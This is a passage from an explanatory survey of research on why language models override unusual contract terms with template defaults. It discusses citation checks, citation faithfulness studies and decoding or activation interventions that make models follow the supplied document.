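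The constraint did not make the models better at choosing what to quote. The average F1 scores for overlap with the reference passages were 37% to 49% with the constraint and 37% to 52% without it. The constraint could also hide a template error. A model that starts to quote "Either party may" and can't continue with "terminate" might be steered into a clause that begins "Either party may assign". An ordinary check afterwards would have caught an invented quotation, but it would miss this error because the quotation is genuine, though about something else.

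### Citation features and extracted answers

Some model interfaces have citations built in. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the interface splits a document into sentences, the model refers to them in a standard format, and the software supplies the cited text and its location. An earlier version of *Citations* guaranteed that these references point to real places in the supplied documents. In Anthropic's own tests, the feature produced citations with higher recall and precision than prompting did.

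An answer can still be wrong when its reference is valid. When developers extract several values from a document, Anthropic's citation feature doesn't guarantee that every value will be present or have a citation, so Anthropic tells them to check both. The feature also can't cite scanned PDFs that have no extractable text, which rules out many old contracts.

In the documentation's example of streamed output, the citation comes after the text it supports. This use of citations makes an answer easier to check, but the model still answers before it quotes. A developer could get closer to quote-first answering with two requests, first asking the model only for the relevant passages, then giving it the cited text and asking the manager's question. Developers can also divide the document into their own blocks. If each clause were one block, a citation would return the whole clause, including any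 exception in its second sentence.

Another approach is to show the user only extracted text instead of a written answer. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, applied this approach to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. Their system finds passages related to a query and highlights the words that answer it. The model can't paraphrase a clause incorrectly because it doesn't write any text, but it can still highlight the wrong text.

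To measure this, the researchers paired 20 queries with five retrieved passages each. They judged 47 of the 100 passages relevant and marked the words in them that answered the query. A small model trained for the task scored an F1 of 53.6%, against 48.7% for the best large language model. The small model highlighted nothing in 60 passages, fairly close to the 53 that were irrelevant, while one of the large models left only 35 unhighlighted. One query was about the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding some of the data). Four of the systems highlighted parts of a retrieved passage that had plenty of statistics about a similar dataset but did not mention downsampling.

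The test is small, and the researchers marked the answers themselves. But this mistake is to be expected when a contract leaves something out. A manager who asks for the limit on liability might get an exact quotation of the clause on how much insurance the cleaning company must carry. The program would accept the quotation, so the procedure needs a separate check that the passage answers the question.

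### Quotations that support only part of the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how often an exact quotation fully supports a claim. With a model's help, they wrote 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and gave 14 models the same relevant sections. The models had to write short answers and attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Each claim came before its quotation, so the study did not test quoting first.

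The researchers used three main measures. Coverage, the share of claims with a citation, ranged from 49.6% to 100%. Exact copying, the share of quotations that pass the matching rules, ranged from 66.2% to 100%. Among claims with an exact quotation, strict support is the share whose quotations support every detail, and it ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. The table covers half of the models and shows how many of all their claims passed these tests. The last column gives the result when the researchers changed the prompt to require a quotation that supported every point of the claim.

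| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
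| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

The stronger models almost always copied quotations accurately, but the quotations did not always support the whole claim. In one case, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and its quotation supported the aspirin but not the week. A model would leave the same gap if it quoted a clause allowing termination "on notice" and then reported 30 days' notice.

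Another model searched the sections again for the missing support and found it in 87% to 98% of these cases, depending on which model had written the answer, so most of the gaps did not come from invented details. Counting this support raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its quotations had been too short, and its long, detailed sentences were harder to support fully.

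The new prompt raised strict support for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Some of the gain may come from longer quotations, because the old prompt asked for a "short" passage and quotations under the new one were 27% longer. The share of all claims with full support rose by about 9 points on average, with changes ranging from −4.8 to +18.3 points. That comparison uses each model's first run under the old prompt, which for most models was worse than the two repeat runs. The gain is about 7 points when measured against the average of all three runs.

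The exact levels also depend on the judge. The main judge, a language model, agreed with one human annotator on 89% of a sample of 70 claims and with another on 91%, but using a stricter model as the judge lowered GPT-5 mini's strict support from 79.0% to 65.9%. The study barely tests whether a model will answer "not stated", because the guidelines contained an answer to every question.

### Passages on the right topic

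A model checking an answer against a quotation has to notice when the passage is about the right subject but doesn't support the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with citations from American court opinions and lawyers' briefs. The model read a paragraph and the page it cited, then judged whether the page supported the paragraph. In some tests, Verma replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. In others, he changed only the page number, so the model saw a different page of the same decision.

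The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, a paragraph quoted a court on the need to analyse statements in context, but the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and attributed to it a sentence about context that the page did not contain.

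In about two-thirds of its explanations for accepting wrong pages, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly or explicitly stated the point. When the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the accepted page 92% of the time. A simple text search would have revealed this, which is a good reason to have a program, not a model, check for exact matches.

Verma then wrote a page-grounded prompt telling models to look for the quoted words on the page, judge that page rather than the whole case, and distinguish sharing a topic from supporting a claim. The share of wrong pages the models caught rose by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. Looking for quoted words doesn't fully explain the improvement, since GPT-5 also gained 10.5 points on opinions where the paragraph contained no quotations.

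False alarms rose too, by 1 to 25 points. Suppose 10 citations in a set of 100 are wrong. At the rates for court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning would catch about 5 of them with the ordinary prompt and wrongly flag 14 good ones. With the page-grounded prompt, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag 20. The trade-off varies a great deal between models: Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 points on opinions with only one extra point of false alarms.

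Models accept a passage because its topic is right, which is worrying for template override. The hotel's clause is on the right topic for the wrong answer "either party may terminate on 30 days' notice", so a model that checks the answer against the clause could approve it. The mismatch should be easier to see than in Verma's wrong pages, which usually discussed something else in the same case, because the hotel's clause gives a different number and names only one party. But the study didn't test contradictions of this kind.

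### What a true quotation can miss

Suppose the termination clause is clause 12, and a schedule at the back of the agreement adds, "Clause 12 does not apply during the first six months." A model that quotes clause 12 and answers from it will pass every check and still mislead a manager who wants to leave in the second month. The remedy is a second search for anything that limits the quoted passage. A program can list every other mention of "clause 12", and the model can be asked whether any text delays the right, adds conditions to it or takes it away. These specific questions should work better than "Are there any exceptions?", as specific questions did when Fox and colleagues' models looked for omissions in clinical notes.

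The success of the second search in the clinical study is encouraging, but that search was easier than a search for exceptions. The model was looking for missing text to support a claim it already had. To find exceptions, it has to look for text that would undermine its answer, with no description of what that text looks like. Exceptions also don't always mention the clause they change.

Definitions cause an error that is harder to notice. The agreement might define "days" as days on which banks are open, so that 7 days' notice lasts at least nine calendar days. The answer "7 days" repeats the contract's wording, but the manager will read it in the ordinary sense and may stop paying too early. A program can prevent many of these errors by collecting the terms in the definitions section and adding the definition of any that appear in the quoted passage. It shouldn't rely on capital letters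 to identify defined terms, because contracts sometimes define ordinary lower-case words. It could also miss a definition given in brackets inside another clause.

The model can also quote the right clause and then answer from the default: "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 7 days' written notice, so either party can leave after a week." Models do tend to make errors when they move from copying to writing. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support in the source 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as the sentences they copied. Copied text has support almost by definition, so the comparison doesn't show that quoting improves answers. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's contract audit, requiring a model to justify its answers with exact quotations barely reduced content errors.

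One remedy is to leave the model less to write: it could fill in a short form with words from the quotation, such as "The Customer" for who may terminate, "7 days" for the notice period and "written" for the form of notice. A program can then check each entry against the quoted clause and reject any that don't appear there, such as "either party" or "30 days". This works for names, numbers and dates, but not for questions that require judgement, such as whether a missed cleaning shift is serious enough to end the contract.

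For those questions, a second model in a separate conversation could receive only the quotation and the answer, and check whether the quotation supports each part of the answer. The second model might share the first model's expectations and approve the same mistake, so the quotation should also appear beside the answer, where the manager can check one sentence that begins "The Customer may terminate" much more easily than a 40-page agreement.

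## Why a citation may not show where an answer came from

Readers who see a citation beside an answer usually assume that the cited passage supports the answer and that the model took the answer from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate properties. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to produce that statement.

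In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One of its documents states that Berlin is the capital, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took its answer from the document about the capital, citing that document is both correct and faithful. If it already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the same citation is correct but unfaithful. A model that knew the answer might also cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", which would be neither correct nor faithful. Both unfaithful citations are post-rationalised, because the cited passage did not produce the answer. A reader who checked the nightlife document would see that it doesn't support the answer, but a citation to the document about the capital looks the same whether the model used that document or answered from memory.

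As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, whether a source supports a statement doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. Anyone can therefore judge correctness by comparing the statement with the source, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about how the model reached its answer.

Models that search the web have difficulty even citing pages that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage.

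### Changing a value and asking again

The counterfactual edits that measure override can also test faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues used them with general-knowledge questions whose answers contained a number, usually a date. The model first received five retrieved passages and cited them in its answer. The researchers then chose a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. The researchers discarded the roughly one-fifth of cases where the answer contained neither value.

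In one case, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 but cited three edited passages that gave 1952. In another, it followed the edited passages and answered that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. The iPhone answer is false, but its citation correctly shows where it came from. Someone asking about a contract needs a model that follows the text in this way.

The main test used 800 questions and six small open models.

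| Model | Answers from memory | 95% interval | Memory-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% | 66 of 70 |

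In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the memory-based claims had a citation, almost the same share as for claims that came from the passages (93% to 98%). Readers can therefore learn very little about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation.

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, probably because they knew more of the facts. The difference is clearest between the two smallest models and the largest, since the intervals for the top three overlap. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

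The rates also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. With a shift of two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 8.5%. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The main results used a shift of 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model shows good judgement when it rejects an impossible date, so the smallest shift gives the fairest estimate. That shift is also the closest to an off-template term like the hotel's.

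In about a quarter of its results, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but objected to it. For example, it answered that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that the date might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted these replies as following the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Evidence on stronger models is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 on an automatic measure of citation faithfulness when it answered scientific questions from noisy passages. A system built to correct its own citations scored 0.758. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training. But despite its name, this kind of measure tests whether the cited text supports the claims, so GPT-5.5 could also have scored low because it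 cited carelessly.

### The titles that doubled the rate

Abbas and colleagues' first results were much higher because they had edited the text of the passages but not the titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, a model could still read 2016 in the title. An answer of 2016 would then come from the context, but the test would count it as coming from memory.

The researchers discovered the problem when people judged a sample of the answers without seeing the automatic labels. These judges disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and unedited titles explained 15 of those cases. The researchers then edited the titles too, and dropped cases where the original value appeared in the question. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

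### Why automatic checks miss the problem

Developers often check citations with an entailment model, which judges whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores would identify the memory-based claims. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen memory-based claim gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and the entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models' answers. Three other entailment models did no better overall.

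Abbas and colleagues' explanation, that the citation passes the check because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, is plausible in ordinary use but can't explain this experiment's result, because the edits had removed the original value from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory-based claims cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the passages did. The entailment model still gave the memory-based claims higher support scores on average (0.33 against 0.21). It failed to detect that the cited passages contradicted the claims, much as Verma's models accepted court pages that were on the right topic but did not support the point.

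Searching the text for the date would have caught all 35. In the hotel example, searching the cited clause for "30 days" would also expose the wrong notice period. But a text search can't show where an answer came from when the passage contains the same value, which is the situation Abbas and colleagues describe in their explanation.

They found a better signal in the model's own probabilities. At the point in the answer where the disputed value v appears, they compared the probability of v with and without the passages:

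change = log P(v | Q, C) − log P(v | Q)

As before, Q is the question and C is the context. A small change means that the model would probably have written the value even without the context. This measure gave an average AUROC of 0.77, and a similar one based on the model's uncertainty gave 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered the AUROC to 0.67, because most words in a sentence are not in dispute. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were almost useless, because a passage can make a remembered value and a newly read one look equally likely.

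Even the better signal mostly measures whether the model could have answered from memory, rather than whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value unaided in 220 cases, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. The signal's AUROC within those 220 cases was only 0.65. A model can probably predict the default for most standard terms in a contract, so a detector based on this signal might flag most of the contract.

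Whether such warnings are worth having depends on the cost of a miss. If missing a memory-based claim is c times as bad as raising a false alarm, flagging pays only when

share of flags that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging answers is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are right, and the best rate for any model was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, a quarter is enough. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total harm from misses and false alarms by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by no more than 7.4% for any other. An unnoticed error about a termination right could easily do more harm than three unnecessary checks of a clause, so a weak detector might be more useful for contracts than for trivia.

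Signals from inside the model may work better. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best classifiers identified whether an answer came from memory or the passage with an F1 score of up to 0.96. However, each training example had only one source available, because either the passage lacked the name the model had to supply or the model did not know it. A contract question is harder because the clause and the default are both available. The classifiers also beat an earlier one when the two sources conflicted, but users of commercial chatbots can't see the activations the method needs.

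### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues used a different test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a few words from one of the model's cited statements, added them to another document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

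In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

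Khan and Bhuyan also used a control to measure how often the model cited the passage without the planted words. For relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, the control rate was zero, so the planted words accounted for the whole effect. Planting the words moved the citation for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a set based on other web pages.

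They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and never on whether the citation was faithful. None of the agents did reliably better than the original model, and one did 3 points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The agents worked from fixed passages, though, so their citations might be better when they run their own searches.

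The test shows that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show that one answer in seven came from memory. The model may have read the article about Ledger both times and only attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan also note that, once the words are in the cartoon passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

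van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model either a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer itself mattered less. They suggest that the decision to cite depends heavily on matching names between the document and the question, and may run in parallel with answering. They studied one small model with very short documents and did not trace how it produced the answer.

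Contracts contain many phrases that resemble template answers. A model could take "either party may terminate" from the genre template and cite a payment clause that contains the standard phrase "if either party terminates this Agreement". A manager who opened that clause would find nearly the same words and might be satisfied.

### What reading the cited clause can catch

These faithfulness tests used dates and other encyclopedia facts, not contract clauses, so their rates can't be applied to contracts. But they do show how a citation can mislead someone reading a contract.

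Suppose the model uses the template to answer that either party may terminate on 30 days' notice, and cites clause 12. If clause 12 is the standard clause, the manager has a correct answer and a useful reference, even though the citation is post-rationalised. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that when memory and context agree, the output cannot be used to tell which one the answer came from. They compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage, which helped to identify passages the models had probably seen in training (an average AUROC of 0.84). But they stress that this does not establish which source a particular answer used.

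The harm may come later, when the manager trusts the chatbot on an agreement with an unusual clause because its earlier answers and citations were correct.

If clause 12 lets only the customer terminate, on 7 days' notice, the citation points to text that contradicts the answer. This is much better than no citation for a manager who reads the clause, because they can click through and correct the answer. But a manager who expects the usual terms may skim the clause and miss the difference. Reading the cited clause will also expose a citation on the wrong subject, such as an insurance clause cited for a liability cap that doesn't exist. It won't reveal a schedule elsewhere that changes clause 12, or show whether the model used the clause when the clause and the answer agree.

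Many people never check the citations in a chatbot's answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. They checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students opened or hovered over fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references. Participants in both studies had little to lose from a wrong answer, so people with more at stake, such as a manager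 about to end a contract, might check more often.

A manager can check whether the chatbot is answering from a standard clause instead of the agreement by running a small version of the substitution test. The manager changes "30 days" to "45 days" everywhere in a copy of the agreement, including headings and summaries, and asks the same question in a new conversation. If the answer is still 30 days, the model isn't following the clause, even if it cites it. If the answer changes to 45 days, the edited text influenced that answer, but the model could still fall back on the default for another term.

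## Changing how the model weighs the document

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can change how it calculates an answer. In the log-odds sum, they can shrink the prior or enlarge the evidence directly, whereas in a prompt they can only ask the model to do so. Researchers have tested such methods mostly on small open models and short passages with false facts. The documents closest to contracts in these tests were regulatory ones, and no test measured how often a model replaces an unusual clause with the default.

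### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

For each piece of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called its state, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer makes two additions:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention consists of many attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from different words earlier in the text. The feed-forward part processes each piece of text separately, and researchers often regard it as a store of learned associations. When a model is about to write the hotel's notice period, one head might bring in "7" from the clause while other parts supply "30" from training.

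Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for such rivals in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1,200 heads. They gave it a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome", asked for the capital, and blocked different internal connections. When the model answered from memory, blocking its access to "Rome" made the remembered answer more likely, but blocking its access to "France" in the same statement made that answer less likely. So the false statement was helping to trigger the true answer. A contract might work the same way if words like "services agreement" call up the usual terms, though nobody has traced this.

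Some attention heads in the middle and later layers mainly promoted the capital the model remembered, and others promoted the one stated in the context. Jin and colleagues call them memory heads and context heads. Switching off memory heads raised the average share of answers that followed the context from 50.3% to 88.8% across eight models. The gain was larger for Llama 2 7B when the false claim came in a short document, from 4.0% to 73.4%. Telling that model to use the context had not helped, with a share of only 2.2%. Switching off memory heads also raised scores on ordinary questions with retrieved passages by 6.2% on average. But the heads may have other functions, and Jin and colleagues did not test what else the model loses when they are switched off.

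Because every layer adds to the state, a feed-forward layer could restore "30" after a head has copied "7". *ParamMute* (2025) compared suppressing selected feed-forward layers with suppressing attention or whole layers, and concluded that the feed-forward layers were more central to recalling trained answers. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 XL result, where switching off late feed-forward layers had little or no effect. The choice of layers may explain the difference. On one measure, the suppression in *ParamMute* also had only a modest benefit, since removing it raised the model's reliance on memory by about 0.8%.

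### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that permanently switching off a fixed set of memory heads can backfire. They gave the model Gemma two kinds of false context, a one-line statement and a coherent passage that argued for the same false answer. With the one-line statement, they picked the four heads whose removal most favoured the context's answer. With the coherent passage, removing two of those four instead lowered the probability of the context's answer, by 17 and 13 percentage points.

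Removing more heads at once can also make the result worse. Li and colleagues wanted the model to give the true answer despite a coherent false passage. The true answer initially had a probability of 0.03, which rose to 0.12 with the most useful head switched off and to 0.24 with the top three off. With the top ten off, it fell back to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped individually. Their explanation is that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Without an earlier head, a later head that was copying from the context may start retrieving a fact learned in training instead.

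Adjusting attention heads that were chosen using one-line statements about capitals could worsen a model's answers about a 40-page contract. Fouilhé and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about interventions on single heads. A developer would have to choose the heads using contracts and test them on both short extracts and full agreements, with standard and unusual clauses.

Li and colleagues' own method, JuICE, uses only attention heads that help in every kind of conflict tested. It records those heads' outputs in an unmodified run of the model, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run, so the added signals come from before any intervention could disturb them. Across five tests of following the context, JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for switching off heads.

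Much of that gain came from a task in which the model had to end a proverb with an unusual word, where accuracy rose from 24.5% to 75.4%. NQ-Swap, the set of altered passages from Longpre and colleagues, is much closer to a question about a contract, and accuracy there rose only from 18.5% to 35.3%. A simpler method that does not modify the heads scored 34.7% on the same test.

### Subtracting what the model expected

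The simpler method is context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Before writing each word, a model gives every possible next word a score, and a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Context-aware decoding calculates the scores with and without the document, then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without the document

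The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 0 leaves the model unchanged. The correction changes the answer using the same comparison that, when made at the disputed word, helped to detect answers the model gave from memory.

Suppose the model is about to write the hotel's notice period, and only "30" and "7" are likely. The scores in the table are invented.

| | Score for "30" | Score for "7" | Probability of "7" |
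|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| With the document | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Adjusted, a = 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 62% |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 5 | 7 | 88% |

The clause has raised the score for "7" by three points, which is not enough to overtake "30". The correction counts that rise again, and with a = 1 it puts "7" two points ahead. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, work out when such a reversal happens. In terms of one word's lead over another, their result is

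adjusted lead = lead with the document + a × (lead with the document − lead without it)

The lead of "7" over "30" is −1 with the document and −4 without it, so the adjusted lead is −1 + 3a, which is positive when a is greater than one-third. If the document had already put "7" slightly ahead, the correction would only widen the lead. That still matters when the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, because it would often pick "30" if the lead were narrow.

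The formula also shows that the method can't help if the model has taken in nothing from, say, a clause on page 40. The lead is then the same with and without the document, so the bracket is zero and no value of a changes the answer.

An agreement might have the standard 30 days' notice and a payment clause that mentions 60 days. Without the document, "30" scores 5 and "60" scores 0. With it, "30" still scores 5, but the payment clause raises "60" to 2. The document and the prior both support "30", which has a probability of 95%. With a = 1, the scores become 5 and 4, and the probability of "30" falls to 73%. With a = 2, they become 5 and 6, and the model writes "60". The method penalises "30" for its high score without the document, even though "30" is correct.

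### Results with a fixed strength

Shi and colleagues set a to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for conflicts. On the altered NQ-Swap passages, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised that model's accuracy on the unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%, probably because the model had been making poor use of any passage. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been further trained to follow instructions, was already much more accurate and gained less on the altered passages (from 73.0% to 77.1%). It lost 3 points on the unaltered ones, but Shi and colleagues point out that its training had included those questions. If a model already follows documents well, the correction may help little on unusual clauses and make its answers on standard ones less accurate.

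Later tests found much larger losses. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary decoding with the fixed correction and three methods that adapt to the conflict. The table shows the paper's accuracy figures for Llama 3 8B. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the share of questions that would have to involve a conflict for each method to outperform ordinary decoding overall.

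| Method | Unaltered passages (TriviaQA) | Altered passages (NQ-Swap) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 88.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Fixed correction, a = 1 | 55.8% | 56.0% | 79% |
| COIECD | 87.5% | 52.1% | 18% |
| AdaCAD | 86.3% | 58.3% | 17% |
| DCRD | 88.0% | 65.3% | 3% |

If one contract question in 20 concerned an off-template term, only DCRD would prevent more errors than it added at these rates. The two columns come from different question sets and a small model, so the break-even shares are rough. They also count all errors equally, though a mistake about an unusual clause may do more harm.

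Jiang and colleagues explain how the fixed correction damages an answer that the model had right. The correction also changes the score for ending the answer, and can make it too high or too low. Llama 3 8B ran on after the answer, copying whole sentences from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of web pages from its training data. An answer about a contract, if cut short in this way, might name the customer but leave out the notice period.

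Some of the losses in Jiang and colleagues' tests come from exact-match scoring, which marks a correct but long-winded answer as wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues still found heavy losses when they used GPT-4o to judge whether the meaning was right.

### Methods that adapt the strength

The adaptive methods try to intervene only where the document and the prior disagree. AdaCAD sets the correction strength, a, at each word based on how much the model's probabilities with and without the document differ, so it changes little when they match. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed strength corrects too much when the sources agree and too little when the conflict is subtle. It combines several signals, including the model's confidence.

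Zhou and colleagues' own method, DCRD, uses a small classifier to predict whether there is a conflict, based on how much attention the model pays to the context, and intervenes only if it predicts one. The classifier was right 84.7% of the time for Llama 2 7B. When they trained it on one set of questions and used it on another, answer accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The classifier would probably need retraining for contracts, where a conflict with a loose expectation may look different from a conflict with a fact.

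These gains may not carry over to other tests. Jiang and colleagues tried the fixed correction, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA on questions where the passage was right and the model's unaided answer was wrong, as with an off-template term. None of the four methods beat ordinary decoding on any of the four main models. On three of those models, ordinary decoding already answered 86.5% to 91.3% of these questions correctly, which left little to correct.

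Jiang and colleagues propose a method that can also move the model back towards its prior. At each word, it compares the highest probability the model gives any next word with the document and without it. If that probability is higher with the document, the method strengthens the document's influence. Otherwise, it weakens that influence. This makes sense for web passages that may be wrong. When the passage was false but the model could answer correctly without it, accuracy rose from 1.0–5.3% to 15.8–33.3%.

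For a contract, the same rule could make an override worse. In the 30-or-7 example, the model gives "30" a probability of 98% without the agreement and 73% with it. Because of that drop, the method would give the agreement less weight and move the answer further towards "30". The results show some sign of this problem. When the passage was right and the prior wrong, the method scored 2 to 4 points lower than ordinary decoding on three of the four models, but 15.5 points higher on Llama 3 8B.

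Two other approaches use the document's wording to decide where to intervene. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the scores of words the source supports. *Accept or Repair* (2026) lets the model answer normally, searches the passage for support, and applies a contrastive correction only if it finds none. It also rejects a repair that repeats the answer the model gave without the passage, if the passage favours another answer. Both would help if "30" appeared nowhere in the hotel's agreement. But if invoices were due within 30 days, the payment clause could make the wrong notice period look supported.

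### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the model's state directly. Bae and colleagues tried it on three small Llama 3 models that had to write Python programs after the prompt had announced, for example, that a familiar function no longer existed. They averaged the model's state over prompts with such a conflict and over prompts without one, and took the difference. They kept only the part of it along the direction that best separated answers based on the prompt from answers based on training. The resulting vector s shifts the state h during an answer:

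new state = h + s (towards training) or h − s (towards the prompt)

The researchers counted steering as successful when it changed a program that had ignored the announcement into one that followed it. Steering succeeded in 5.7% to 23.9% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the rates were only 10.5% and 5.7%.

They also built a vector from questions about capitals and Olympic winners and used it on the programming tasks. For the largest model, steering towards the prompt worked 9.2% of the time, and the success rate for both directions combined was 12.6%. A vector built from trivia is therefore unlikely to fix many errors in answers about contracts.

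*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports better transfer between kinds of text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's state into simpler patterns, and adjusts a handful of them. The paper chose the patterns using passages with swapped names and found that the same settings also improved answers about passages written from scratch to support a false answer. This is encouraging for longer, more natural text, but both tests concerned facts.

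### Training on small errors of detail

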